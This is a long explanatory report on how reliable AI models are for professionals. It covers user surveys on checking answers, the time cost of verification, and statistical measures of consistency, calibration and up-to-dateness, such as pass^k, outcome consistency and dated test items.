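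The user also has to open the source, because a citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study of doctors, those who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no citation, but only 35% when it had one. An accountant who opens the link and sees that the guide dates from March knows to look for later notices from the tax authority.

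## How professionals respond to answers they cannot rely on

Opening a source, checking its date and looking for a later notice take time, and a professional who has to do this for every answer may gain nothing by asking an assistant. Most users say they check at least some answers, but the few studies that observe people at work show less checking. Those studies can miss checks made outside the chat.

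### What Claude users told Anthropic

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7% of them, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3%. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not always the main concern of those who raised it.

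The 26.7% comes from a question about ways AI could develop that would go against what the person values. Someone who had only been annoyed by a wrong answer might not have mentioned it there. Across the whole interview, 37% said that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said that AI helps them decide. Anthropic compared five pairs of benefits and harms, and this was the only one in which more people mentioned the harm. Of the people who mentioned unreliability, 79% spoke from experience.

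People in law, finance, government and healthcare raised the subject nearly twice as often as average. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable answers themselves, yet lawyers reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. These findings are compatible if lawyers use AI for questions of judgement more than other people do, since heavier use brings more good answers and more bad ones. The interviews can't confirm this because they show how many people mentioned an experience, not how often each person had it.

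The respondents were active Claude users, so the figures leave out anyone who gave up on Claude because of its mistakes. Claude itself classified the answers. The category covers invented facts, fake citations, other errors and the burden of checking, so it does not show how many people had trouble with outdated knowledge or with answers that changed between runs. It also overlaps with other categories. One respondent complained that a confident but often wrong assistant creates a permanent "fact-check tax", and Anthropic filed the remark under misinformation.

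### Noticing an error without knowing its cause

Users can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing why, and the cause determines what they should do next. In *Sword and Shield*, Lim, Shi and colleagues (2025) observed 25 people in Singapore playing a game about disinformation with the help of a chatbot. One player asked for the country's gross domestic product and saw that the reply was wrong by a factor of ten. The player then asked what year it was, and the chatbot answered 2022.

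The player had found two faults, and probably only the second was related to the age of the training data. The first was a figure for national output that was ten times too small, and an old figure would rarely be that far off. The researchers, not the players, named the knowledge cutoff as an obstacle. They could date it only to between September 2021 and January 2024, because the developers of this older open model had not published a date.

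Many of the players cross-checked the chatbot's answers on the web. This works whether an answer is outdated or inconsistent, so they did not need to know which problem they had. A user who asks the same model again does need to know, because asking again does not give the model newer information.

### What people say about checking

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI system at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). In the previous 30 days, 81% had received at least one answer they considered inaccurate. Most respondents (94.7%) checked answers some of the time, while 39 people never did and 14 always did. The 94.7% includes people who checked only rarely, so it does not show that most people checked regularly.

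The most common checks were looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave and seeing what other people had said. Comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating were the least common. The list of checks did not include asking the same chatbot again, so the survey does not measure how many people look for inconsistency that way.

Respondents cared most about knowing when a chatbot was unsure of its answers on health (79%), law (77%) and money (72%), compared with 59% for everyday information. The respondents were members of the public, and a lawyer may not want the same thing as a client. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey.

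Showing users how confident a chatbot is may help less than people expect. Users disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One participant said that high confidence would mean the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels slightly changed how accurate a reply seemed, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the reply was correct.

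Some people check a chatbot's answers out of habit rather than distrust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, 69.9% of them students. Two thirds agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and respondents' trust in the chatbot had almost no correlation with whether they did (0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1). Respondents most commonly checked facts (68.0%), followed by numbers (51.6%) and work output (47.7%). Pyae compares such checking to proofreading, which careful writers do even when they expect few mistakes.

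The correlation of 0.01 between trust and checking depends partly on five people who gave the same response to every item. When Pyae removed them, the correlation became −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so people may check slightly less as their trust grows. The survey also measured trust and checking with only one question each, and people may exaggerate how often they check because it makes them look careful. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that users check only when they are suspicious. An accountant who generally trusts an assistant may still look up every deadline, because a wrong one is expensive.

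### What people do

People who doubt an answer do not always check it. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people without training in data visualisation as they made charts with ChatGPT, in 60 sessions. Eight of them voiced doubts about its output, including one who said, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs." The study found that only two of these eight tried to verify the data, once each, as did one other participant.

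In 26 of the sessions, ChatGPT produced at least one chart that was unusable or hard to use, or the participant wrote down a false conclusion, or both. Two participants with the same data on film budgets and earnings got line charts that had almost the same design but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other, without mentioning that it had made a choice. Neither chart looked wrong, so to notice the difference, a user would have had to ask how ChatGPT calculated the figures or compare charts with a colleague.

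Participants tended to react to faults they could see, such as overlapping marks, but 11 of 16 attempts to remove clutter failed. One participant said a small adjustment had "completely wrecked the entire chart".

Professionals would probably check more than the participants, who were novices working on invented tasks and faced no consequences for a wrong chart. The researchers also counted attempts to verify from what people typed, so they would have missed anyone who looked at the data file without mentioning it. But a professional who uses an assistant outside their own speciality is in a similar position, with doubts and no quick way to settle them.

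Users may check work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with more than one exchange from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document, an app or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question its reasoning. They were also more likely to specify a format and give examples, so they were still interested in the result.

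Those differences are small and have innocent explanations. A programmer can test code by running it, which does not appear in the chat, and facts may matter less when designing an app than in a legal analysis. However, the pattern fits Oliveira and colleagues' finding that evaluators accepted wrong answers when they were well written.

### How often people ask again

There is little evidence on how often professionals repeat a question, and the closest thing to a direct count covers general users. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations released in 2024. In conversations with more than one turn, users repeated a request without adding anything new in 4.77% of messages, and tried again with a clarification, correction or other feedback in another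 26.51%.

Users added something in about 85% of retries, which makes retries a poor test of consistency, because an answer may have changed in response to the user's comment rather than by chance. The counts also exclude anyone who opened a new chat to ask again. Models have improved since then, and people may now retry less often.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands by themselves. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% when interruptions are included. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the version the developer saved.

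Although the developers pushed back on every second prompt, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and its ratings were close to those of human judges on a sample. Correcting a draft seems to be the ordinary way of working with these agents. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they may be more experienced or more demanding than most.

Other follow-up messages have nothing to do with reliability. Three quarters of Pyae's respondents said they often ask a chatbot to rephrase, shorten or improve its answer. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that users of a creative assistant reformulated their requests more often in chat than in an ordinary search gallery (44.4% against 33.1%). Most of the chat requests were adjustments such as "make it bluer".

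Researchers can tell the two kinds apart only by asking the user. In a pilot described in *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up prompts and 12.0% of those without. Bad answers probably caused many of the follow-ups, so the difference does not show that asking again causes failures. One participant sent 16 follow-ups in a conversation whose transcript contained no sign of a problem. The participant rated it 4 out of 5 and noted that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

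None of these sources measures how often lawyers or clinicians ask again before relying on an answer. Their work may well produce fewer visible retries than programming, because they have no program that can fail and reveal an error.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Half of the people Anthropic interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit of AI, and 18% to 19% mentioned losing time, partly because they had to check the results. The same person can report both because some tasks are much quicker to check than others.

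*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers' duty to check AI output can cancel out the time AI saves them. eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026) gives Yuvaraj's formula, in which the net value of AI equals the efficiency gains minus the costs of verification. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* objects that the argument rests on no new evidence and that law firms adopt AI for particular parts of a case. The objection is fair, because the net value can be positive or negative, and determining which requires figures for the specific task.

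It helps to separate the costs of checking, retrying and repairing errors that nobody caught. Let *S* be the minutes a task takes without the assistant and *n* the average number of attempts with it. Each attempt takes *a* minutes to request and read and *c* minutes to check. An error slips through with probability *e* and takes *R* minutes to repair. On average,

$$\text{minutes saved} = S - n(a+c) - eR$$

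Suppose an accountant uses an assistant for two tasks, and it is right 80% of the time on both. One task is to write a spreadsheet formula that divides costs among departments. Checking the formula takes two minutes, because the parts must add up to a known total, and catches 90% of errors. The other task is to write a note on how several recent rule changes affect a client. Checking the note takes 40 minutes, because the accountant must read each rule and look for later amendments, and catches only half of the errors. The accountant retries until an answer passes the check, so the retry formula gives *n* and *e*.

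| | Spreadsheet formula | Note on rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time without the assistant (*S*) | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Asking and reading, per attempt (*a*) | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Checking, per attempt (*c*) | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Average attempts (*n*) | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| Chance of a missed error (*e*) | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Repairing a missed error (*R*) | 60 minutes | 600 minutes |
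| Average result | 25 minutes saved | 27 minutes lost |

The assistant is equally accurate on both tasks, and it could save three times as much time on the note. But using it for the note takes more time than it saves, because checking is slow and a missed error means correcting filings and making an awkward call to the client.

Skipping the check would make matters worse, but the accountant might not notice for a while. Four times out of five, the note would be right and the accountant would finish 85 minutes sooner than by hand. The fifth note would be wrong and take 515 minutes longer than by hand. On average, the accountant would lose 35 minutes a note, even though most notes would save time. People may therefore overestimate the time they save, especially if errors come to light months later.

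If the assistant linked every statement to the current rule and showed its date, and this cut the check from 40 minutes to 10, the accountant would save about 7 minutes a note instead of losing 27. When Pyae asked people what would give them confidence without double-checking, they most often asked for sources.

Retrying wastes more time when every new answer repeats an outdated rule. An accountant who spots the old rule on the first check and then writes the note by hand spends 135 minutes on a job that would have taken 90. Each further retry could add another 45 minutes.

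The person who saves the time is often not the one who has to deal with the error. *AI Debt* therefore argues that organisations should measure AI's effect on the whole workflow, not just on the individual user. If a trainee passes on the note without checking it, the trainee's timesheet shows 85 minutes saved, while a partner's shows the 40 minutes of checking or the ten hours of repairs.

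## How to measure consistency

The assistant was right 80% of the time on both of the accountant's tasks. That figure can mean that the assistant succeeds at every task four times in five, or that it always succeeds at four tasks in five and always fails at the fifth. In the second case, the firm can find out which tasks the assistant fails at and stop giving it those, but in the first, it can fail at any task on any day.

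### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures tell these cases apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

At 80% per run, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%.

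| Assistant | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at every task four times in five | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always succeeds at four tasks in five | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass@k suits work where successes can be identified, for example by running tests on a program, while pass^k suits work where every answer must be right. If five colleagues each ask the first assistant about the same deadline, there is only a 33% chance that all five get the right date.

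*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k in a test where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Because of this variation, researchers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Raising the overall accuracy to the power *k* gives the right answer only for the first of the two assistants in the table.

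Nobody knows *p* exactly, so a tester has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the estimates are

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose eight of ten runs succeed. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. The shortcut of raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. They also caution that a perfect record does not prove that a task always succeeds. An assistant that is right 74% of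 the time will still get ten out of ten about once in twenty tests.

These estimates are valid only if earlier runs cannot affect later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A chat assistant with memory can carry its first answer into the second run, so each run needs a new chat with memory turned off.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training, using 20 runs of each of the 507 business tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Training raised the success rate on a single run by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. The two versions did not differ significantly at pass@5 or pass@20, which count a task as solved if at least one of 5 or 20 runs succeeds. Training had apparently made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes,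 which helps a user who asks only once.

### Outcome consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure called outcome consistency. If a share *p<sub>t</sub>* of the runs of task *t* succeed, the score over *T* tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

| Successes in five runs | *p* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
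| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The score measures how often two runs agree on success or failure, rescaled so that a coin toss gets 0 and perfect agreement gets 1. If one run in five fails (*p* = 0.8), two runs have the same outcome 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the score is as low as 0.36.

A task that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside an accuracy figure. If three colleagues asked an assistant for the same date and got 31 October, 30 November and 12 November, all wrong, the assistant would still score 1 because the measure records only success or failure.

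The score is also too high when there are few runs. The observed share of successes varies around the true *p*, and squaring turns that variation into an upward bias. With *K* runs, the average score for a task is

$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

With five runs, a task that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The bias is largest for the least consistent assistants, so it makes them look closer to the others than they are. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use a standard correction for the variation between runs that also works here. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of successes, the corrected score is

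$$1-\frac{4K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

For four successes in five, this gives 0.2 instead of 0.36. For three successes, it gives −0.2, which makes no sense for a single task, but the average over many tasks is correct.

### Fifteen models compared

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into 12 measures. Consistency covers whether an agent's repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness is how well an agent performs when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords a request. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

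The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced from 50 tasks to 26 because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each model attempted each task five times with the same instructions. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

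Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version with 14 models, gives outcome consistency scores from 30% to 75%. The team later corrected a mistake in how that version stated the calculation, so the range may have changed.

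Prompt robustness is accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Like any total score, it misses changes that cancel out, as when a rewording makes a model fail one task but pass another. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some did much worse when the request was merely reworded. The drops were larger on GAIA than on airline tasks. An airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading has limited effect, while an agent on the open web may run an entirely different search.

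Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but smaller models were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Their method may also explain part of the difference. Small models fail more often, and a model that always fails counts as consistent. The researchers suggest this is probably why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. The small models also ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models, which do not let users set a temperature, ran at their default settings.

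### Calibration and discrimination

An inconsistent assistant would be easier to work with if it warned users when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of these ratings. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing.

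An assistant can have one without the other. Suppose two assistants each answer ten questions and get seven right.

| Stated confidence | Average calibration gap | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0 points | 50% |
| 90% on right answers, 20% on wrong ones | 13 points | 100% |

The first assistant is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user find the three wrong answers. The second is less well calibrated but far more useful, because a user can find all three mistakes by checking every answer with a low rating.

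Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, although most models' ratings there were still no better than chance at identifying failures. It did not improve on GAIA, and it got worse for some of the newest models. A user of a model with good calibration but poor discrimination may get a fair idea of how often it is right overall, but no warning when a particular answer is wrong.

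Errors in the answer key can distort these results. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, calibration improved markedly, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the Princeton study, found the opposite kind of miscalibration. Five OpenAI models were asked to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the papers' code. The agents succeeded on 93% of runs but rated their confidence at only 32% on average. No agent's ratings separated successes from failures better than chance. Confidence fell as the agent's tools produced more errors, but those errors were unrelated to whether the agent succeeded.

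### Deciding whether two answers agree

A consistency test for a chat assistant has to compare the meaning of its answers, including the wrong ones. Simple scoring software does this badly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that was right only 67% of the time, mainly because it rejected correct algebra in an unfamiliar form.

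Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge, but the judge makes mistakes too. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and people then regraded them. The two agreed on 88.3% of answers. The judge rejected 10.8% of answers that people accepted, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough, and accepted 0.9% that people rejected. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% by the judge's grades and 72% by the people's.

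Errors like these matter even more in a test of consistency, where most pairs of answers should match. Let *A* be the true rate of agreement, *m* the chance that the judge misses a match and *f* the chance that it sees a match where there is none. The judge will report

$$A_{\text{reported}} = A(1-m) + (1-A)f$$

The grades in *Beyond Case Law* correspond to an *m* of 15% and an *f* of 3%. With a judge of that quality, an assistant whose answers truly agree 95% of the time would appear to agree only 81% of the time. A firm can correct for this if people label a sample of pairs from its own questions, which gives estimates of *m* and *f*:

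$$A = \frac{A_{\text{reported}}-f}{1-m-f}$$

Each judge needs its own sample. In *RUMBA* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, two judges made errors on a similar share of questions (5.0% and 6.2%), but one was too strict and the other too lenient.

Running the judge several times does not replace this check. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a model marked passages in AI-generated stories for five African communities. For stories in Hausa, the overlap between its runs was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its overlap with human annotators was 0.08 under strict scoring and 0.20 when partial matches counted.

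Differences in meaning also vary in importance. If only one of two answers about the tax deadline mentions the penalty for late filing, the accountant still files on the same day. If the dates differ, a client may be fined. Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and disagreements can be weighted the same way. Suppose 10 of every 100 pairs of answers differ. If eight differ only in whether they mention the penalty (0.25 each) and two differ in the date (1 each), the weighted rate is 4%. If all ten differ in the date, it is 10%.

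A single weighted figure can still hide a few serious conflicts among many trivial ones, so the number of conflicting dates is worth reporting separately. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping measures separate and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A firm that sets its minimum afterwards may be tempted to choose one the assistant has already met.

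### Testing the product as well as the API

Most researchers test models through the developer interface, or API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the results also hold for the products people use. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford team sent each question five times through the API and five times through the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% on the websites.

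| System | Agreement through the API | Agreement in the product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The share of pairs that disagreed rose from 3.1% to 5.2%, an increase of two thirds, even though the average gap looks small. On one set of questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking's agreement was 18.4 points lower in the product.

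When the researchers added copies of the system prompts circulating online, agreement through the API fell close to the level in the products, so these hidden instructions may cause much of the inconsistency. Adding the prompts did not close the gap in accuracy, and changing the temperature and similar settings made little difference either. The researchers could not confirm that each website used exactly the same model as the API, so some of the gap may come from different models.

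The comparison probably understates how much answers vary in everyday use, because the team turned off memory and, where possible, web search. Search can also draw on different kinds of source in the product and the API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, found that ChatGPT cited mostly editorial and review sites in the product but leaned towards manufacturers' sites through the API. A firm should therefore test the product its staff use, with the same features turned on, and use the API for tests too large to run by hand.

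### More questions or more runs

Every test has a limited budget, and running each question more often leaves money for fewer questions. An accuracy score is uncertain partly because the test contains only some of the questions people might ask, and partly because each run can turn out differently. Zhou and colleagues express this for *N* questions with *R* runs each as

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

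Here σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance between questions in the chance of success, *p*, and μ<sub>w</sub> is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of the same question. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding questions shrinks both.

Suppose a hypothetical assistant is 80% accurate. It is always right or always wrong on 80% of questions, and right about 72% of the time on the rest, so σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> is 0.12 and μ<sub>w</sub> is 0.04. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, for four ways of allocating 1,000 runs.

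| Questions × runs | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.3 points | Cannot be measured |
| 500 × 2 | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 200 × 5 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 × 10 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

Running each question once is best for measuring accuracy but gives no information about consistency. Running many questions twice measures average consistency slightly better than running fewer questions five times.

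These figures assume that questions cost nothing to write. If each question costs *c<sub>p</sub>* to prepare and each run costs *c<sub>g</sub>*, the best number of runs for measuring accuracy is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If writing and checking a question takes £20 of an expert's time and each run costs 20p, the best number of runs per question for the invented assistant is about six.

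Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would therefore have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. They advise starting with two or three runs per question, checking how much the results vary, and using the rest of the budget for more questions. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

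A common mistake is to treat repeated runs as extra questions. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences between assistants look real. When Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty intervals properly, they could not distinguish between the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

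The balance changes if a firm cares only about a fixed list, such as the 50 questions its staff ask most. The firm then has no other questions to generalise to, so extra runs reduce all the remaining uncertainty. It may also want to know which of the 50 are unstable, which takes many runs. If a question gets a different answer 10% of the time, two runs will reveal it only 18% of the time, five runs 41% and twenty runs 88%.

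*Position* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then giving most of the remaining runs to the questions whose results varied most. An unstable question might get no further runs if its first few answers happened to match. A firm could guard against this by setting a minimum number of runs for questions where a mistake would be expensive.

Some of the budget can also go to rewording the questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a general-knowledge test to the choice of questions. Using the budget first for more questions and then for new wordings roughly halved the error. A test still needs to repeat some questions with identical wording for comparison.

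### Is consistency worth measuring separately?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on accuracy alone to make a model reliable, because it guarantees consistency only when it is perfect. They note that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect researchers to keep designing harder tests as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that developers can find and fix, while the other fails on a different set each time.

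The objection is stronger than this reply implies. At a given average accuracy, outcome consistency is lowest when every task has the same chance of success. An assistant that is 80% accurate can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but one that is 99% accurate must score at least 0.96, and its pass^5 must be at least 95%. In the small sample tested by Nadgir and colleagues, the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Harder tests do not settle the matter either, because a new benchmark does not make the questions people ask at work, such as an accountant's question about a filing deadline, any harder.

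The agents that succeeded 93% of the time still could not identify their own failures. Even 99% accuracy may not be enough for a system that acts without human review. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering in such high-stakes work.

Another objection is that people sometimes want variation. A programmer whose automated system runs an agent on every code change needs the same result each time, but a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, even though it would score very well on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and reply that users of their framework can change the weight of a measure or leave it out.

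A test for an accounting firm can score answers about deadlines on whether they agree with each other. When the assistant is asked for ways to lower a client's tax bill, the test can instead score each suggestion on whether it is lawful and fits the client.

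## How to measure currency, alone and together with consistency

A tester can measure consistency by comparing an assistant's answers with each other, without knowing the right ones. Measuring currency requires an answer key, which also goes out of date.

### Why a fixed test set stops working

In the tax example, an old answer key would mark the old deadline right and the new one wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the answer keys had become in five popular sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time and used software to look up the current answers. By 19 July 2025, the keys were outdated for 24% to 64% of these questions, depending on the set. One key still named China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. Between 8% and 24% of a model's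 answers were up to date but marked wrong. The share of outdated keys may be somewhat overstated, because the software was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check.

A fixed set of questions also gets easier as newer models train on text that contains the answers. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of finance agents in which every question has a fixed date, lists as a limitation that future models may answer from training what they are supposed to look up. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) shows the extent of this problem in FreshQA, 600 questions that other researchers wrote to test up-to-date knowledge. Without web access, GPT-5.2 answered 72% of them correctly, and 47% of those with fast-changing answers. On new questions about events in November and December 2025, it answered 21.5% correctly. Some of those were lucky guesses. For example, several models inferred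 that the CIA was the US agency that had struck a Venezuelan dock.

### The dated test item

Each item in a currency test consists of a fact's old value, its new value, the date of the change and the date of asking. In the tax example, the old value is 31 October and the new one is 30 September. If the authority published its notice on 14 July 2026 and the change took effect at once, an accountant who asks on 10 September is asking 58 days after the change. The item needs the date of asking because the right answer on 10 June was still 31 October.

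With both values on record, a tester can sort the replies by kind of failure.

| Class | Example reply on 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current | "30 September." |
| Out of date | "31 October." |
| Otherwise wrong | "12 November." |
| Abstaining | "It was 31 October at my last update, but it may have changed." |
| Denying the change | "There is no 30 September deadline. Returns are due on 31 October." |

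Denials appear mostly when the question mentions the new value, as in "Does the new 30 September deadline apply to this client?" They should be a separate class because they can lead a user to reject correct information.

Some replies give both the old value and the new one. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) is the most thorough published set of dated items. It has 7,995 questions about Vietnam's reform of 1 July 2025, which merged 63 provinces into 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Most of the questions have the old answer stored beside the new one where the two differ. Claude Fable 5.1 often gave the old province and then added that it had changed. The scoring software counted whichever name came first, but when Phan and Nguyen read a sample of answers that began with the old province, they judged that about a third settled on the new one. A tester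 therefore needs a rule for such replies, and the sensible one is to score the value that a reader would act on.

Results also need to be broken down by how long ago each change happened. Suppose an assistant is current on 50% of changes from the last three months and on 90% of older ones. It scores 70% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 82% if only a fifth of the changes are recent. If a firm keeps adding questions and never retires any, recent changes become a smaller share of the test, and the score rises even though the assistant has not improved.

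A model's published cutoff doesn't reliably show which changes its training covered, because the effective cutoff varies by subject. *FutureBench* (2026) uses dates only to form two groups, 1,827 questions on events up to April 2024 and 1,802 on events from November 2024 to April 2026. Each model then answers every question without supporting text, which shows directly which facts it can reproduce.

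### Tests that renew their questions

RealTimeQA, from 2023, took new questions from quizzes on news websites, but got only about ten per release. FreshQA kept its questions fixed and updated the answers. This takes less work but lets models learn facts that change slowly. Both depended on people to write the questions.

Newer tests automate much of that work. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan have promised to renew *LiveNewsBench* every quarter, and estimate that one release cost $700. A language model writes each question and its answer from several news articles, then answers the question again from the same articles. The test keeps the question only if the two answers match. A person still rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds 200 questions a month about Chinese and US financial markets. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur,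 Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the update history of Minecraft, and can generate a new set of questions whenever the game has changed enough.

| Test | New material | How the key stays correct | Gap as a test of currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | Quarterly | Avoids questions whose answers may change; a person checks 200 | No outdated answers to detect |
| FinCutBench | Monthly | Recomputes figures from dated data; experts check a sample of the rest | Web search stays off |
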